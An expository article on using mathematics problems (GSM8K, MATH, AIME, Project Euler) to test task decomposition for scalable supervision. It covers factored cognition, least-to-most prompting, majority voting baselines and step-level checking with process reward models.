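# Mathematics problems as tests of task decomposition: word problems, competition problems and what they measure

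## What a decomposition test is and why mathematics is used for it

Decomposition means splitting a task into smaller tasks whose answers combine into an answer to the whole. Researchers who study the supervision of AI systems are interested in it because they expect these systems to produce work that no person can judge as a whole, and they want to know whether people could still judge it piece by piece. A decomposition test is an experiment on that question. The experimenter gives parts of a problem to workers (people or language models) who each see little more than their own part, then combines their answers and checks whether the result is right. The problem very often comes from mathematics, because solutions there divide into steps and a machine can mark the answer.

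### Judging an answer in pieces

Training a machine learning system requires some signal of how well it is doing. This is usually a set of examples with correct answers, a score that approximates quality, or at least a person who can tell good outputs from bad ones. Malyska and Unger (2019), in *Meta-reasoning CSC2547 Presentation*, a set of course slides from the University of Toronto, ask what happens when a problem is too complex for any of these. Their example is comparing two designs for a transit system. One could train a model to imitate human judgements of such designs, but people who glance at two route maps and pick one are probably poor judges of which network would serve a city better.

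The hope is that a supervisor who can't judge the whole comparison can judge parts of it. A person can check, for example, whether the cost estimate for the northern tunnel includes its stations, or how many people live within ten minutes' walk of a given stop. If every part is right and the parts are combined correctly, the verdict on the whole is right too, even though nobody judged it directly. But if the supervisor approves forty sound estimates and a bad rule for adding them up, the verdict will still be bad.

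*Factored Cognition*, a tutorial from Ought, a non-profit research lab that did much of the early work on the subject, makes the same point about whole AI systems, which it places on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Developers optimise outcome-based systems end to end and supervise only the final results. They build process-based systems from task decompositions that people can understand, and supervise the reasoning steps directly. Process-based supervision therefore depends on decomposition, since a supervisor can only inspect steps that somebody has written out separately.

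### Factored cognition, amplification and the bounded worker

The idea is usually presented as a thought experiment, like the one on the project page for Ought's *Factored Cognition*. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. They can look up facts, do calculations and weigh a few considerations, but if the question concerns a field of physics they have never heard of, they will run out of time long before they have learned enough. The person is then allowed to delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy is just as capable and motivated and also has 15 minutes of its own time, but runs so fast that its answer comes back at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. The process can be repeated by giving each copy 100 copies of its own, and so on.

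One step involves 101 workers and about 25 hours of thinking. Two steps involve 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 workers and about 2,500 hours, which is more than a working year, though the person at the top still spends only a quarter of an hour. After n steps there are 1 + 100 + 100² + … + 100ⁿ workers. The thought experiment therefore removes the limit on available labour. It leaves open whether 2,500 hours of work, divided into quarter-hours and connected only by what the workers write down, can achieve what one person could in the same number of hours.

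Factored cognition is the hypothesis that complex tasks can be solved by breaking them into smaller ones, or can be often enough for the method to be useful. The term also refers to the research programme that investigates this hypothesis. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans give what they describe as a loose formulation: recursive decomposition can solve complex cognitive tasks by turning them into self-contained, interpretable sub-tasks that are easier than the original. The strongest version covers any cognitive task, with pieces of about ten minutes each. Weaker versions cover only some tasks or allow longer pieces, and they should be distinguished from the strongest version because evidence for them is much easier to find.

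A subquestion is self-contained if someone can answer it without seeing the original problem. Goldhaber and Evans explain that when the task is a hard physics problem, the person who answers a self-contained subquestion need not even know that physics is involved. Ordinary teamwork hardly ever meets this strict standard. The engineers who design an electric car's steering and those who design its motor divide the labour, but they all know they are building a car and constantly use that knowledge.

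A bounded worker is a person or model allowed only a little time or text per piece of work. Ought (2018) tried several such limits on human volunteers. In one series of experiments, each person had ten minutes. In another, most people had 90 seconds for each workspace, the screen that holds one subquestion. The 90-second limit forced people to split the work, but it also made them frantic, and Ought suspected that the hurry made the problems needlessly hard. It came to prefer a limit on text, for example 400 characters in and 400 characters out, with no time limit.

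Each worker's time is limited, even though a person with a free afternoon would do better, partly because a worker without limits might solve the problem alone, and the experiment would then not test decomposition. Another reason is training. Ought wants to record what people do in small, explicit pieces of work, train a model to imitate them, and then apply the model repeatedly. This is a central component of Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Paul Christiano's approach to building AI systems that do what their makers intend. "Distillation" means training a fast model to reproduce the answers of a whole slow tree of workers, so that the next round of amplification can start from something better than one person. As a reader commented under the post by Goldhaber and Evans, data on what a person does in ten minutes is far easier to collect than data on what they do in ten years.

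Ought's early experiments also give some idea of how much time decomposition adds. Over two months, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar places. In all but one session, they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when a group divided the work, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they began. Ought found factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and doubted that the sessions had reached its core difficulties.

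### What a test needs

An experimenter who wants to run such a test has to find five things.

1. A task that a single bounded worker cannot finish within the limit. Otherwise there is nothing to test.
2. A rule for splitting it. Ought's tutorial uses the word "recipe" for a program that describes how to break down a task. The experimenter can write the recipe in advance or leave the workers to invent one as they go.
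3. Workers, with a stated limit on their time or text.
4. A way to combine their answers into an answer to the whole.
5. A known true answer to compare the result with.

Even with all five, the outcome is hard to interpret without a solo baseline, meaning one worker who attempts the undivided problem with the same total budget as the divided team. If the team fails at a problem that no single member could have solved in a week, the splitting may not be the cause. Ought had this problem with mathematical programming puzzles. The volunteers' skill varied so much that some of them could not have solved the puzzles undivided, which made it difficult to tell which failures were due to decomposition.

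Of the five, the known answer is the easiest for mathematics to provide. A problem-setter works out the answer once, and a computer can then mark any number of attempts by comparing the last line of each with an answer key, a method called final-answer grading. SAT questions also come with an answer key, but a pure guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, while a guess at a three-digit number is almost never right.

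Mathematics problems can also be generated by the thousand. Transit systems can't, and nobody can know in advance which of two is better. EleutherAI, an open research group, chose arithmetic for a factored-cognition experiment with the language model GPT-3 partly because examples are so easy to generate. GPT-3 also did arithmetic badly, which left room for decomposition to help, and EleutherAI reports a major improvement once it decomposed the task.

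The results of separate steps in a mathematics problem can often be combined by a rule that is part of the mathematics, so nobody has to weigh one result against another. To multiply 47 by 36, one worker can find 47 × 30 = 1,410, another can find 47 × 6 = 282, and a third can add the results to get 1,692. None of the three needs to know what the others are doing or what the sum is for. Each step also permits a local check, a test that uses only that step and the few earlier results it relies on. Someone who doubts the 282 can redo that multiplication without checking the rest. Reading comprehension offers much less of this. If three people each summarise a paragraph and a fourth has to say what the author is implying, it is unclear how to check any single summary.

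Workers are no cheaper in mathematics than in other fields, but an experimenter can at least use a language model to get equally skilled workers for every piece of a problem.

Multiplication is a misleading example of how to split a problem, because schoolchildren are taught the rule for long multiplication, while for a new problem somebody has to find the rule. Derek Elkins, a research engineer at Ought, used questions and answers to implement an evaluator for the lambda calculus, a small programming language that can express any computation. Ought reports that after humans answered questions about two small expressions, the software could evaluate every later expression by itself. Question-and-answer trees can therefore carry out any procedure that a computer can. When a team of bounded workers fails at a problem, the tree could in principle have carried out a solution, but the workers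 failed to find one while working in short stretches. Mathematics problems differ enormously in how much of this discovery they require, which is the main reason an experimenter's choice of problem set matters.

### The problem sets, from school arithmetic to proofs

The easiest set in common use is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) to test language models. It has about 8,500 word problems, roughly 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes 2 to 8 steps, nearly always using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. The paper's sample problems have whole-number answers: 6 cookies, 616 dollars, 147 kilograms of dog food. The largest models of 2021 did poorly on the set, but current ones get nearly all of it right.

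In one of the three problems that Cobbe and colleagues display, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party. Six people attend, including her. Half of them drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. How many sodas are left? Tina bought 36 and the group drank 9 + 8 + 5 = 22, so 14 remain. The printed solution gives 11 because its author wrote the total drunk as 5 + 9 + 8 + 3 = 25, adding a stray 3 that looks like the number of people in the first group. Checking the sum with a calculator would not reveal the mistake, since the four numbers do add up to 25. A reader has to compare the sum with the earlier lines to notice that the 3 is a number of people, while the others are numbers of sodas.

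Such a mistake survived even though the quality control was fairly serious. Freelancers hired on Upwork wrote the first thousand problems with solutions, and the data-labelling company Surge AI organised the rest. Writers could use seed questions from GPT-3, alter them or ignore them. Cobbe and colleagues told them to explain their work as fully as possible and to avoid re-using settings or templates, and measured how similar the problems were to catch those who did. Workers then re-solved every problem, but not the ones they had written themselves. If the new final answer differed from the old one, the team fixed the problem or discarded it. A second round on a smaller sample still produced disagreement on 1.7 per cent of the problems. Cobbe and colleagues use this figure as their estimate of the share with serious errors or ambiguities, and they acknowledge that subtle errors may be more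 common.

An error rate under 2 per cent is low enough for most purposes. But the re-solving compared only final answers, and the team mentions no line-by-line check of the written solutions. Researchers can therefore rely on GSM8K to grade final answers, but they have less evidence that the steps in its solutions are correct.

MATH, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021, is much harder. It contains 12,500 problems, mostly from American high-school competitions, each with a full written solution. Cobbe and colleagues thought it was too hard for the models of the day to be a good measure of progress. A typical hard problem is to find the product of the real parts of the two solutions of x² + 2x = i, where i is the square root of −1. Completing the square gives (x + 1)² = 1 + i, and careful work with square roots then gives (1 − √2)/2. This exact answer can also be written as ½ −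 √2/2, so a grading program has to recognise that the two forms are equal.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, avoids that difficulty because its fifteen answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. One problem from 1986 is to find the largest positive integer n such that n + 10 divides n³ + 100. The solution starts from n³ + 1000, which factors as (n + 10)(n² − 10n + 100) and is therefore always divisible by n + 10. If n + 10 also divides n³ + 100, it must divide the difference, 900, so the largest possible n is 890. A bounded worker who was given n³ + 1000 could do any of the remaining steps in a minute or two. Thinking of n³ + 1000 can be called the key idea, meaning the observation, construction or change of view after which the rest of a solution is routine. No obvious list of smaller questions leads to it.

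Project Euler is a website with problems that require both mathematics and a computer program. Goldhaber and Evans give the simple example of finding how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. There are more than 190 million ways, so a solver needs a way to count them without listing them and then has to write code that applies it. The site checks the answer automatically. The problems Goldhaber and Evans selected would have taken one of their players 20 to 90 minutes alone, which made them suitable for an experiment in which strangers each worked on a problem for ten minutes before passing it on.

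Olympiad problems, named after competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, are at the far end of the range. Many of them ask for a proof. The first problem of the first international olympiad, in 1959, was to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is irreducible for every natural number n. A complete proof fits on one line: 3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4) = 1, so any common factor of the numerator and denominator must divide 1. Such problems can't be graded by the final answer because the conclusion is given in the question, so a person or a program has to judge the argument itself.

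Difficulty, ease of splitting and ease of grading change at different points along this series. Grading stays easy through AIME and Project Euler and becomes hard only with proofs, but splitting stops being straightforward much sooner. The problems in the middle are therefore the most useful for testing decomposition without paying expert graders, because a machine can mark the answers and the solver isn't given a method.

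Ought's early plans went further than any of these sets. In 2018 it proposed to study exercises from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets to such an exercise has ordinarily worked through the earlier chapters, solved dozens of simpler problems and acquired concepts and hunches that are hard to put into words. Ought wondered whether a large group of people, each working for at most 15 minutes, could replace that slow private learning with something written down. It had not settled how, but one early idea was to have the workers record the meaning of each term and proposition in the relevant chapters, so that others could later ask whether one statement implies another. Because this would take a very large tree of workers, success by a few dozen volunteers would be strong evidence for the hypothesis, but their failure would be only weak evidence against it.

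### Two claims about mathematics as a test

Researchers who run these tests tend to treat mathematics as a clean first test of decomposition. The answer is fixed before the experiment starts and the steps are explicit, so when a team that divided the problem gets it wrong, the experimenter has a good chance of finding the line where the error occurred. If splitting problems did not work even under these conditions, there would be little reason to expect it to work on transit systems.

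The competing claim is that mathematics is easier to split than most tasks. The statement of a mathematics problem contains nearly everything a solver needs apart from standard knowledge, so a solver can work on one piece separately without losing much context, and each step is either valid or not. Few of the tasks for which people want better supervision are like that. Both claims could be true, in which case success on mathematics would show that decomposition can work, but not how far beyond mathematics it works.

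## Splitting a word problem into subquestions

GSM8K consists of problems like this one. A bakery sells 3 trays of 12 rolls in the morning and half as many rolls in the afternoon, at $2 a roll. It spends a quarter of the money on flour. How much is left?

Six subquestions lead to the answer:

1. How many rolls did the bakery sell in the morning? 3 × 12 = 36.
2. How many did it sell in the afternoon? 36 ÷ 2 = 18.
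3. How many did it sell all day? 36 + 18 = 54.
4. How much money did it take? 54 × $2 = $108.
5. How much went on flour? $108 ÷ 4 = $27.
6. How much is left? $108 − $27 = $81.

Question 1 needs only the text of the problem. Question 2 needs the 36, question 3 needs the 36 and the 18, question 4 needs the 54, question 5 needs the 108, and question 6 needs the 108 and the 27. Every question after the first needs the answer just before it, so six workers would have to work one after another and would save no time. The only benefit of splitting this problem is that each piece stays small, with no question needing more than two earlier results.

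Making the subquestions of a word problem more self-contained moves more of the work to the person who splits it, and the list of subquestions doesn't show that work. A worker given only "How many did it sell in the afternoon?" and the number 36 can't answer, because the question leaves out "half as many". "What is half of 36?" is self-contained, but whoever wrote it had already read the problem, understood what the half referred to and chosen the operation, leaving only the arithmetic.

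It also makes a bad split harder to catch. Suppose the splitter calculates the flour money from the morning's takings alone. The workers then correctly find that 36 × 2 = 72, that 72 ÷ 4 = 18 and that 108 − 18 = 90, and the team reports $90. A worker who had only one of these sums could not have noticed the mistake, though someone who had the whole problem might have.

### Least-to-most prompting

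The best-known method for getting a language model to both split a problem and solve it comes from *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022). The method has two stages. It requires no training, because the model learns what to do from worked examples in its prompt.

In the decomposition stage, the prompt shows a few problems with their subquestions, followed by the new problem. For the bakery, the model might return "How many rolls did it sell in the afternoon?", "How many did it sell in total?" and "How much money did it take?" In the solving stage, a program gives the model these subquestions one at a time. Each prompt contains some solved examples, the subquestions answered so far with their answers, and the next subquestion. The original problem is the final subquestion, so when the model has to work out how much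 money is left, the prompt already contains the 54 rolls and the $108.

Zhou and colleagues compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps before answering but doesn't list subquestions first. For their main test on GSM8K, they merged the two stages into a single pass and used only one worked example, in which Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and together they have 12. The chain-of-thought prompt used the same example without the list of subquestions, so the comparison nearly isolates the list's effect. The model was code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. Its accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

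| Steps in the expected solution | Least-to-most | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 62.39 | 60.87 |
| 2 | 74.53 | 76.68 |
| 3 | 68.91 | 67.29 |
| 4 | 59.73 | 59.39 |
| 5 or more | 45.23 | 39.07 |

Listing the subquestions raised overall accuracy by one and a half percentage points. It slightly lowered accuracy on two-step problems but raised it by six points on the longest ones, which would include the bakery problem. Since the apple example in the prompt has only two steps, Zhou and colleagues take the gain on the longest problems as a sign that least-to-most prompting helps a model with problems harder than those it has been shown.

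The gain from least-to-most prompting over chain-of-thought prompting disappeared with better prompts. Least-to-most prompting reached 68.01 per cent accuracy with seven hand-made decompositions and four solved problems from the GSM8K training set, while chain-of-thought prompting reached 68.61 per cent with the same four solved problems. Most test problems were at most as long as these examples. Subquestions seem to help a model solve problems longer than its examples, but longer examples work just as well.

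The same method made a large difference on some other tasks. When the task was to join the last letters of twelve words, least-to-most prompting was right 74 per cent of the time and chain-of-thought prompting about 32 per cent. On SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands such as "run left and walk" into sequences of actions, the figures were 99.7 and 16.2 per cent. Zhou and colleagues explain that these tasks are fairly easy to split. You can shorten a list of words by taking off the last one, but no rule that simple splits the bakery problem.

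They also report that the model could solve nearly all the GSM8K problems it had failed once it was given a correct decomposition written by hand. If so, most of its failures on GSM8K came from splitting the problem badly. But they give no count, and they don't say how many decompositions were tried for each problem. The result is also less impressive than it sounds, because whoever writes a correct decomposition knows how the solution goes, and the decomposition gives the model much of that knowledge. Zhou and colleagues more or less acknowledge this when they remark that a person who has broken a problem into pieces they can solve has essentially solved it.

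Models sometimes fail more often at answering the subquestions than at splitting the problem. Zhou and colleagues used the questions with numerical answers from DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset. Of 20 random failures they examined, 13 came from a wrong answer to a subquestion, 4 from a bad split and 3 from an error in the answer key.

Skill at splitting problems also doesn't carry over easily from one field to another. A prompt that teaches a model to split word problems about apples does not teach it to split "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires finding two dates and comparing them, so someone has to write new examples for each kind of question. Zhou and colleagues add that a model's splitting can be difficult to generalise even within one field, and they give GSM8K as evidence.

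All of this is weaker evidence for factored cognition than it looks, because the solver sees the whole problem. In the two-stage version for GSM8K, every solved example gives the full text of the problem before the subquestion. The solver can therefore ignore a poor split and do the work itself. In one of the hand-written examples, Pam is half Rena's age, and in ten years Rena will be 5 years older than Pam. The problem is to find Pam's age now. The only subquestion is how much older Rena is today, which is 5 years. The solver still has to set up P + 5 = 2P and solve it, which is most of the problem. It would be much better evidence if workers who each had only one piece of a problem still got the right answer between them.

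### Separate models for splitting and solving

*Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models* (Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan, 2023) came a little closer to a real division of labour. Its method, Socratic CoT (for "chain of thought"), trains one small GPT-2 model to write subquestions and another to answer them. GPT-3, a much larger model, wrote the subquestions used for training.

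On GSM8K, the largest GPT-2 tested on this set scored 14.1 per cent after training on ordinary step-by-step solutions. A single model that wrote both subquestions and answers scored 13.3, and the pair of specialised models scored 17.9. When the solver received subquestions that GPT-3 had written with the correct solution in its prompt, it scored 21.1. All of these scores are very low by later standards. The subquestions helped only when a separate model wrote them, and they helped more when that model was given the correct solution.

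The small splitter wrote the same number of subquestions as the reference for only 42 per cent of problems. Shridhar and colleagues then added a third model to predict the equations of the solution and gave its predictions to the splitter. The predicted equations often failed to solve the problem, but the splitter still did better with them. With the true equations, it matched the reference number for 80 per cent of problems. Apparently, even a rough idea of the whole solution helps in splitting a problem.

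The same paper reports a far larger gain for GPT-3 itself, from 27.5 per cent with chain-of-thought prompting to 47.1 per cent with subquestions. This is hard to reconcile with the gain of a point and a half that Zhou and colleagues found. The baseline is much lower here, and Shridhar and colleagues acknowledge that using more than one example per prompt might have made the comparison fairer. The subquestion method also required at least one extra call to the model. Although Socratic CoT uses separate models, the solver receives the full problem with every subquestion, along with all the earlier subquestions and answers.

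EleutherAI's GPT-3 experiments remove the reading from the task and leave only the arithmetic. In one, the model had to evaluate nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, either directly or by rewriting the expression one operation at a time. Depth is the number of operations the model must do in sequence. In another, the expressions branched. The prompt defined a function f, a function g that uses f twice, and a function h that uses g twice, so finding one value of h takes two values of g and four of f. The model listed the values it needed in one call, found them in further calls, and combined them in another. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

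| Depth | Nested, in steps | Nested, directly | Branched, in separate calls | Branched, directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35 | 15.40 | 22.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 39.45 | 4.40 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 17.20 | 1.60 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Splitting helped at every depth, though accuracy fell quickly as the depth grew. Writing in steps also gives the model more text to compute with, so EleutherAI added a control that padded the direct prompt with blank spaces to the same length. The padded prompt did slightly worse than the plain one, so the gain must have come from the intermediate results, not the extra length.

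The branched version resembles a team of isolated workers more closely than anything in the two papers on word problems. A call that combines values receives the function definitions, one function to evaluate and a couple of earlier results, but not the question at the top of the tree. The branched version's low scores may partly reflect a faulty prompt. The sample that EleutherAI prints lists f(5) = 5 as an earlier result but then calculates with 44, the correct value. Several of its other examples contain the same kind of error, and a model that learned from them would learn not to rely on the numbers it received.

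EleutherAI also tried MathQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice word problems. GPT-3 never scored above 22.5 per cent, and guessing would give 20. EleutherAI suspects that the data were too noisy and that getting from the words to the right calculation still took large conceptual leaps. This fits the results on the other tasks. Splitting helped when a fixed procedure determined the split, but it barely helped when the model had to find the split in a word problem itself.

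### Joining two solvable problems

Researchers can also join two problems that a model can solve. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, did this with 1,200 pairs of GSM8K questions, in which the answer to the first question replaces a number in the second. In their example, 27 unicorns are left in the world, a third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. That makes 6 female unicorns in the Highlands, and the prompt calls this number X. Peter's locker is X cubic inches and a quarter as big as Zack's. Zack's locker is half as big as Timothy's. The model has to find the size of Timothy's locker, which is 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 cubic inches.

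A model that solves a share S₁ of the first questions and S₂ of the second questions when they are asked separately should solve about S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. For example, a model that scores 90 per cent on each set should solve about 81 per cent of the pairs. Hosseini and colleagues define the reasoning gap as the model's actual score on the pairs minus this product. Nearly all the models they tested scored below the product, by the following numbers of percentage points.

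| Family | Larger or dearer model | Smaller or cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 (GPT-4o) | 14.2 (GPT-4o mini) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 5.8 (Pro) | 11.3 (Flash) |
| Llama 3 | 4.9 (70B) | 27.5 (8B) |
| Gemma 2 | 18 (27B) | 37.3 (9B) |

GPT-4o mini scored almost as high as GPT-4o on ordinary GSM8K, so those scores showed little of the difference between them. Specialised training in mathematics didn't remove the problem either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more than 80 per cent of the competition problems in MATH but fewer than 60 per cent of these pairs of school problems.

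Hosseini and colleagues looked for the cause and found it unlikely that models had simply memorised the test, since they did about as well on the altered second questions as on the originals. Some models failed a first question they could solve alone when a second one followed it in the prompt. Others got the first question right but the second wrong, typically by overlooking a detail. In the four models they examined more closely, this happened mainly when the second question depended on the first answer, and an unrelated first question reduced accuracy only slightly.

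The gap also estimates how much a model would gain from handling the two questions separately. The product S₁ × S₂ is roughly what two isolated workers would score if one solved the first question and the other received only the second, with the first answer filled in. By this estimate, Gemma 2 9B would gain 37 points and GPT-4o about one. The estimate overstates the benefit of decomposition, since the pairs already mark the split (X is the answer to the first question) and the model doesn't have to find it. Because GPT-4o would gain so little even with the split marked, today's leading models are unlikely to gain much more on school problems.

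### Training a model to split

The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train models that write long and fairly reliable solutions without being asked to split the problem. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explicit splitting still helps on competition problems with whole-number answers, including AIME problems.

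In one procedure, the model first writes at least three subproblems. It then receives a second prompt with the original problem and the subproblems, and is supposed to solve the subproblems in order before answering the original. Most of the models tested did worse with this procedure than with an ordinary chain of thought. Across four sets of problems, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from 2025, fell from 42.7 to 40.2 per cent, and that of the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 5.6 to 0.4 per cent.

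Liang and colleagues thought the models simply lacked practice at working this way, so they trained them to do it. A solution earned a reward if its final answer matched the key. A set of subproblems earned one if it had the right format, was large enough and led to at least one correct solution. The last condition was waived if none of the sets the model wrote for that problem led to a correct solution. The training did not grade the answers to the subproblems because no key exists for them. The paper reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 46.1 per cent with splitting after this training, and 37.5 per cent after comparable training on ordinary chains of thought.

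More than half of that advantage comes from the comparison model getting worse in training, from a starting score of 42.7 per cent. Splitting beats the untrained model's chain of thought by 3.4 points. In a longer run on 3,700 hard problems, both methods improved, and splitting led by a modest 1.4 points, 51.3 to 49.9.

Two details in the paper matter more for supervision than the scores do. When Liang and colleagues dropped the minimum number of subproblems, the model gradually stopped writing useful ones and went back to solving the problem directly. And after the longer run, only 43 per cent of its solutions addressed every subproblem under its own label, compared with 72 per cent before training. Rewarding only the solutions that did so, which would help a supervisor inspect an answer to each subproblem, raised compliance to 92 per cent but lowered accuracy from 51.3 to 45.2. The model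 seems to have used the subproblems mostly as hints, and this solver, too, had the whole problem in its prompt.

### Ten calls against ten attempts

A team that splits the bakery problem uses one call to the model for the split and six for the subquestions. Checking three of the results brings the total to ten. Comparing this team with a single solo attempt would be unfair, since ten calls tend to do better than one. The right solo baseline is ten attempts at the whole problem, followed by a vote for the most frequent answer. Researchers call this majority voting or self-consistency, although the winner doesn't need a majority. If four attempts give $81, three give $90, two give $54 and one gives $27, the vote returns $81 even though six of the ten attempts were wrong.

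How much voting helps depends on how often one attempt succeeds. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) treats each attempt as an independent trial that succeeds with probability p. The chance that more than half of n attempts are right is then the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over all k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With p = 0.6, most of the attempts are right about 75 per cent of the time when there are 11 attempts and about 98 per cent of the time when there are 101. With p = 0.4, the figure for 11 attempts is only about 25 per cent, and it falls further as attempts are added. In practice, voting can often help even when p is somewhat below one half, because the wrong answers differ from one another, as they did for the bakery.

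Decomposition is most likely to beat majority voting on problems where a solo solver usually makes the same mistake. Voting is hard to beat on problems the solver usually gets right, which for current models include nearly all of GSM8K.

Wang and colleagues compared a range of prompting methods, counting every token (a word or part of a word) that went into or came out of the model. With GPT-3.5, they tested least-to-most prompting and two other methods against majority voting over ordinary chains of thought on five data sets, including GSM8K and MATH. With equal token budgets, majority voting did better in most cases, and the clearest exception was a set of questions about facts. They conclude that the gains previously reported for the other methods came mainly from larger budgets.

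Wang and colleagues did find one case in which a more elaborate method won, the Game of 24, where a player has to combine four numbers to make 24. The method was Tree-of-Thoughts, in which the model proposes partial solutions and judges which are worth continuing. It beat voting by a wide margin with GPT-4, even after they allowed for the extra computation it uses. Accuracy from the solo attempts had levelled off early, so adding more did not help. But with the weaker GPT-3.5, Tree-of-Thoughts lost badly to voting.

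Wang and colleagues used only 100 questions per data set and reported no margins of error, a weakness that Mirzaei (2026) set out to fix in *Sample More, Reflect Less*. Mirzaei estimates that the margin on a difference between two methods would be 3 to 8 points either way, which is larger than many of the differences in question. He tested seven methods on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, using three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For every question he generated 16 solo attempts and repeatedly drew smaller groups from them to estimate the accuracy of voting with any number of attempts up to 16. He could then compare each method with voting that used the same number of tokens.

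None of the 36 comparisons showed a method reliably better than voting. Ten showed one reliably worse, and in all ten the model had checked its own work. Mirzaei did not test least-to-most prompting. The closest method he tested was Plan-and-Solve, in which the model writes a plan before solving the problem, and it was neither reliably better nor reliably worse than voting. He also took eight attempts at each question and had the model pick the best one. Choosing the most common answer among the same eight attempts beat the model's pick by 8 and 11 points on the two data sets with the smallest model, and by 2 points or less with the largest, where the difference could be chance. With small models, at least, a team's answers should be combined by counting them rather than by the model's judgement.

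The choice of which tokens count toward the budget matters particularly for splitting. Mirzaei counts only the tokens that the model writes, whereas Wang and colleagues also count those it reads. Under least-to-most prompting, each call rereads the examples and all the earlier answers, which adds nothing to Mirzaei's count but a good deal to Wang and colleagues'. Isolated workers would read very little, so they might do better in an equal-budget test, but neither study included any.

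A supervisor can check a single step like $108 − $27 more easily than a whole solution, but a solo solver that writes out its chain of thought produces such steps too. Easier checking is therefore a weak reason to prefer the split team if it only ties with the vote.

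## Checking steps one at a time

A solution fails if any step is wrong, so the chance of success falls quickly with length. Suppose a worker gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The probability of getting all n steps right is then pⁿ. If p is 0.95, this is about 74 per cent for the six steps of the bakery problem and about 13 per cent for a solution with forty steps.

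Checking each step before starting the next greatly improves these odds. Suppose a checker rejects 80 per cent of wrong steps and no right ones, and the worker redoes a rejected step until a version passes. Of every 100 attempts, 95 are right and pass, 4 are wrong and go back, and 1 is wrong and passes. One accepted step in 96 is therefore wrong, an error rate of about 0.0104, and all forty steps are right about 66 per cent of the time. The worker needs only about 42 attempts to complete them.

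Rejecting correct steps does much less harm than accepting wrong ones. If the checker also rejected a tenth of the correct steps, the worker would still get all forty steps right about 63 per cent of the time, but would try about 46 steps in total.

The calculation is too optimistic when the worker tends to repeat the same mistake, and more so when the checker misses it too. Suppose the worker always gets 39 of the 40 steps right but gets the remaining step wrong nine times out of ten. Its average error rate is then 2.25 per cent, less than half the earlier rate. If those errors were spread evenly over the steps, the same checker would raise the success rate to 83 per cent. But out of 100 attempts at the difficult step, the checker passes 10 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so the solution succeeds only 36 per cent of the time. If the checker passes every wrong answer at that step, the success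 rate is 10 per cent.

Shared mistakes also limit what a second checker can add. In the original example, a second checker that independently caught 80 per cent of the remaining errors would raise the success rate from 66 to 92 per cent, but one that missed exactly the same errors as the first would leave it at 66. Two copies of the same language model are probably closer to the latter.

Checking steps one at a time is practical because each step in a mathematics solution usually relies on only a few earlier statements. Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, had a language model translate solutions into a formal language and record which earlier statements each conclusion used. In almost all of the solutions, no conclusion used more than four. If that limit holds in a solution of 40 statements, a checker that reads only the relevant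 premises reads at most 4 × 40 = 160 of them, while one that rereads everything up to and including each statement reads 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 statements.

### Training a model to check

People are too slow to check every step that a language model writes, so researchers train other models to do it. An outcome reward model is trained on many sampled solutions to each problem, graded only on their final answers, and learns to predict those grades. A process reward model is trained on labels for individual steps and learns to predict whether each step is right. In the version that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the model scores each step using the problem and everything written up to the end of that step, so its check is not strictly local.

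The researchers compare whole solutions by multiplying their step scores. If the model gives the six bakery steps scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97, 0.60 and 0.98, the solution scores about 0.55. This resembles pⁿ with a different p for each step, but it doesn't require errors to be independent. Each score estimates the chance that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, so the product estimates the chance that all the steps are right. Multiplying counts slightly against long solutions. Six steps that score 0.98 each give 0.89, and twenty give 0.67.

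The difficulty is getting the step labels. Lightman and colleagues showed human labellers solutions to MATH problems written by a version of GPT-4. The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but didn't advance the solution. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method. The data set, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

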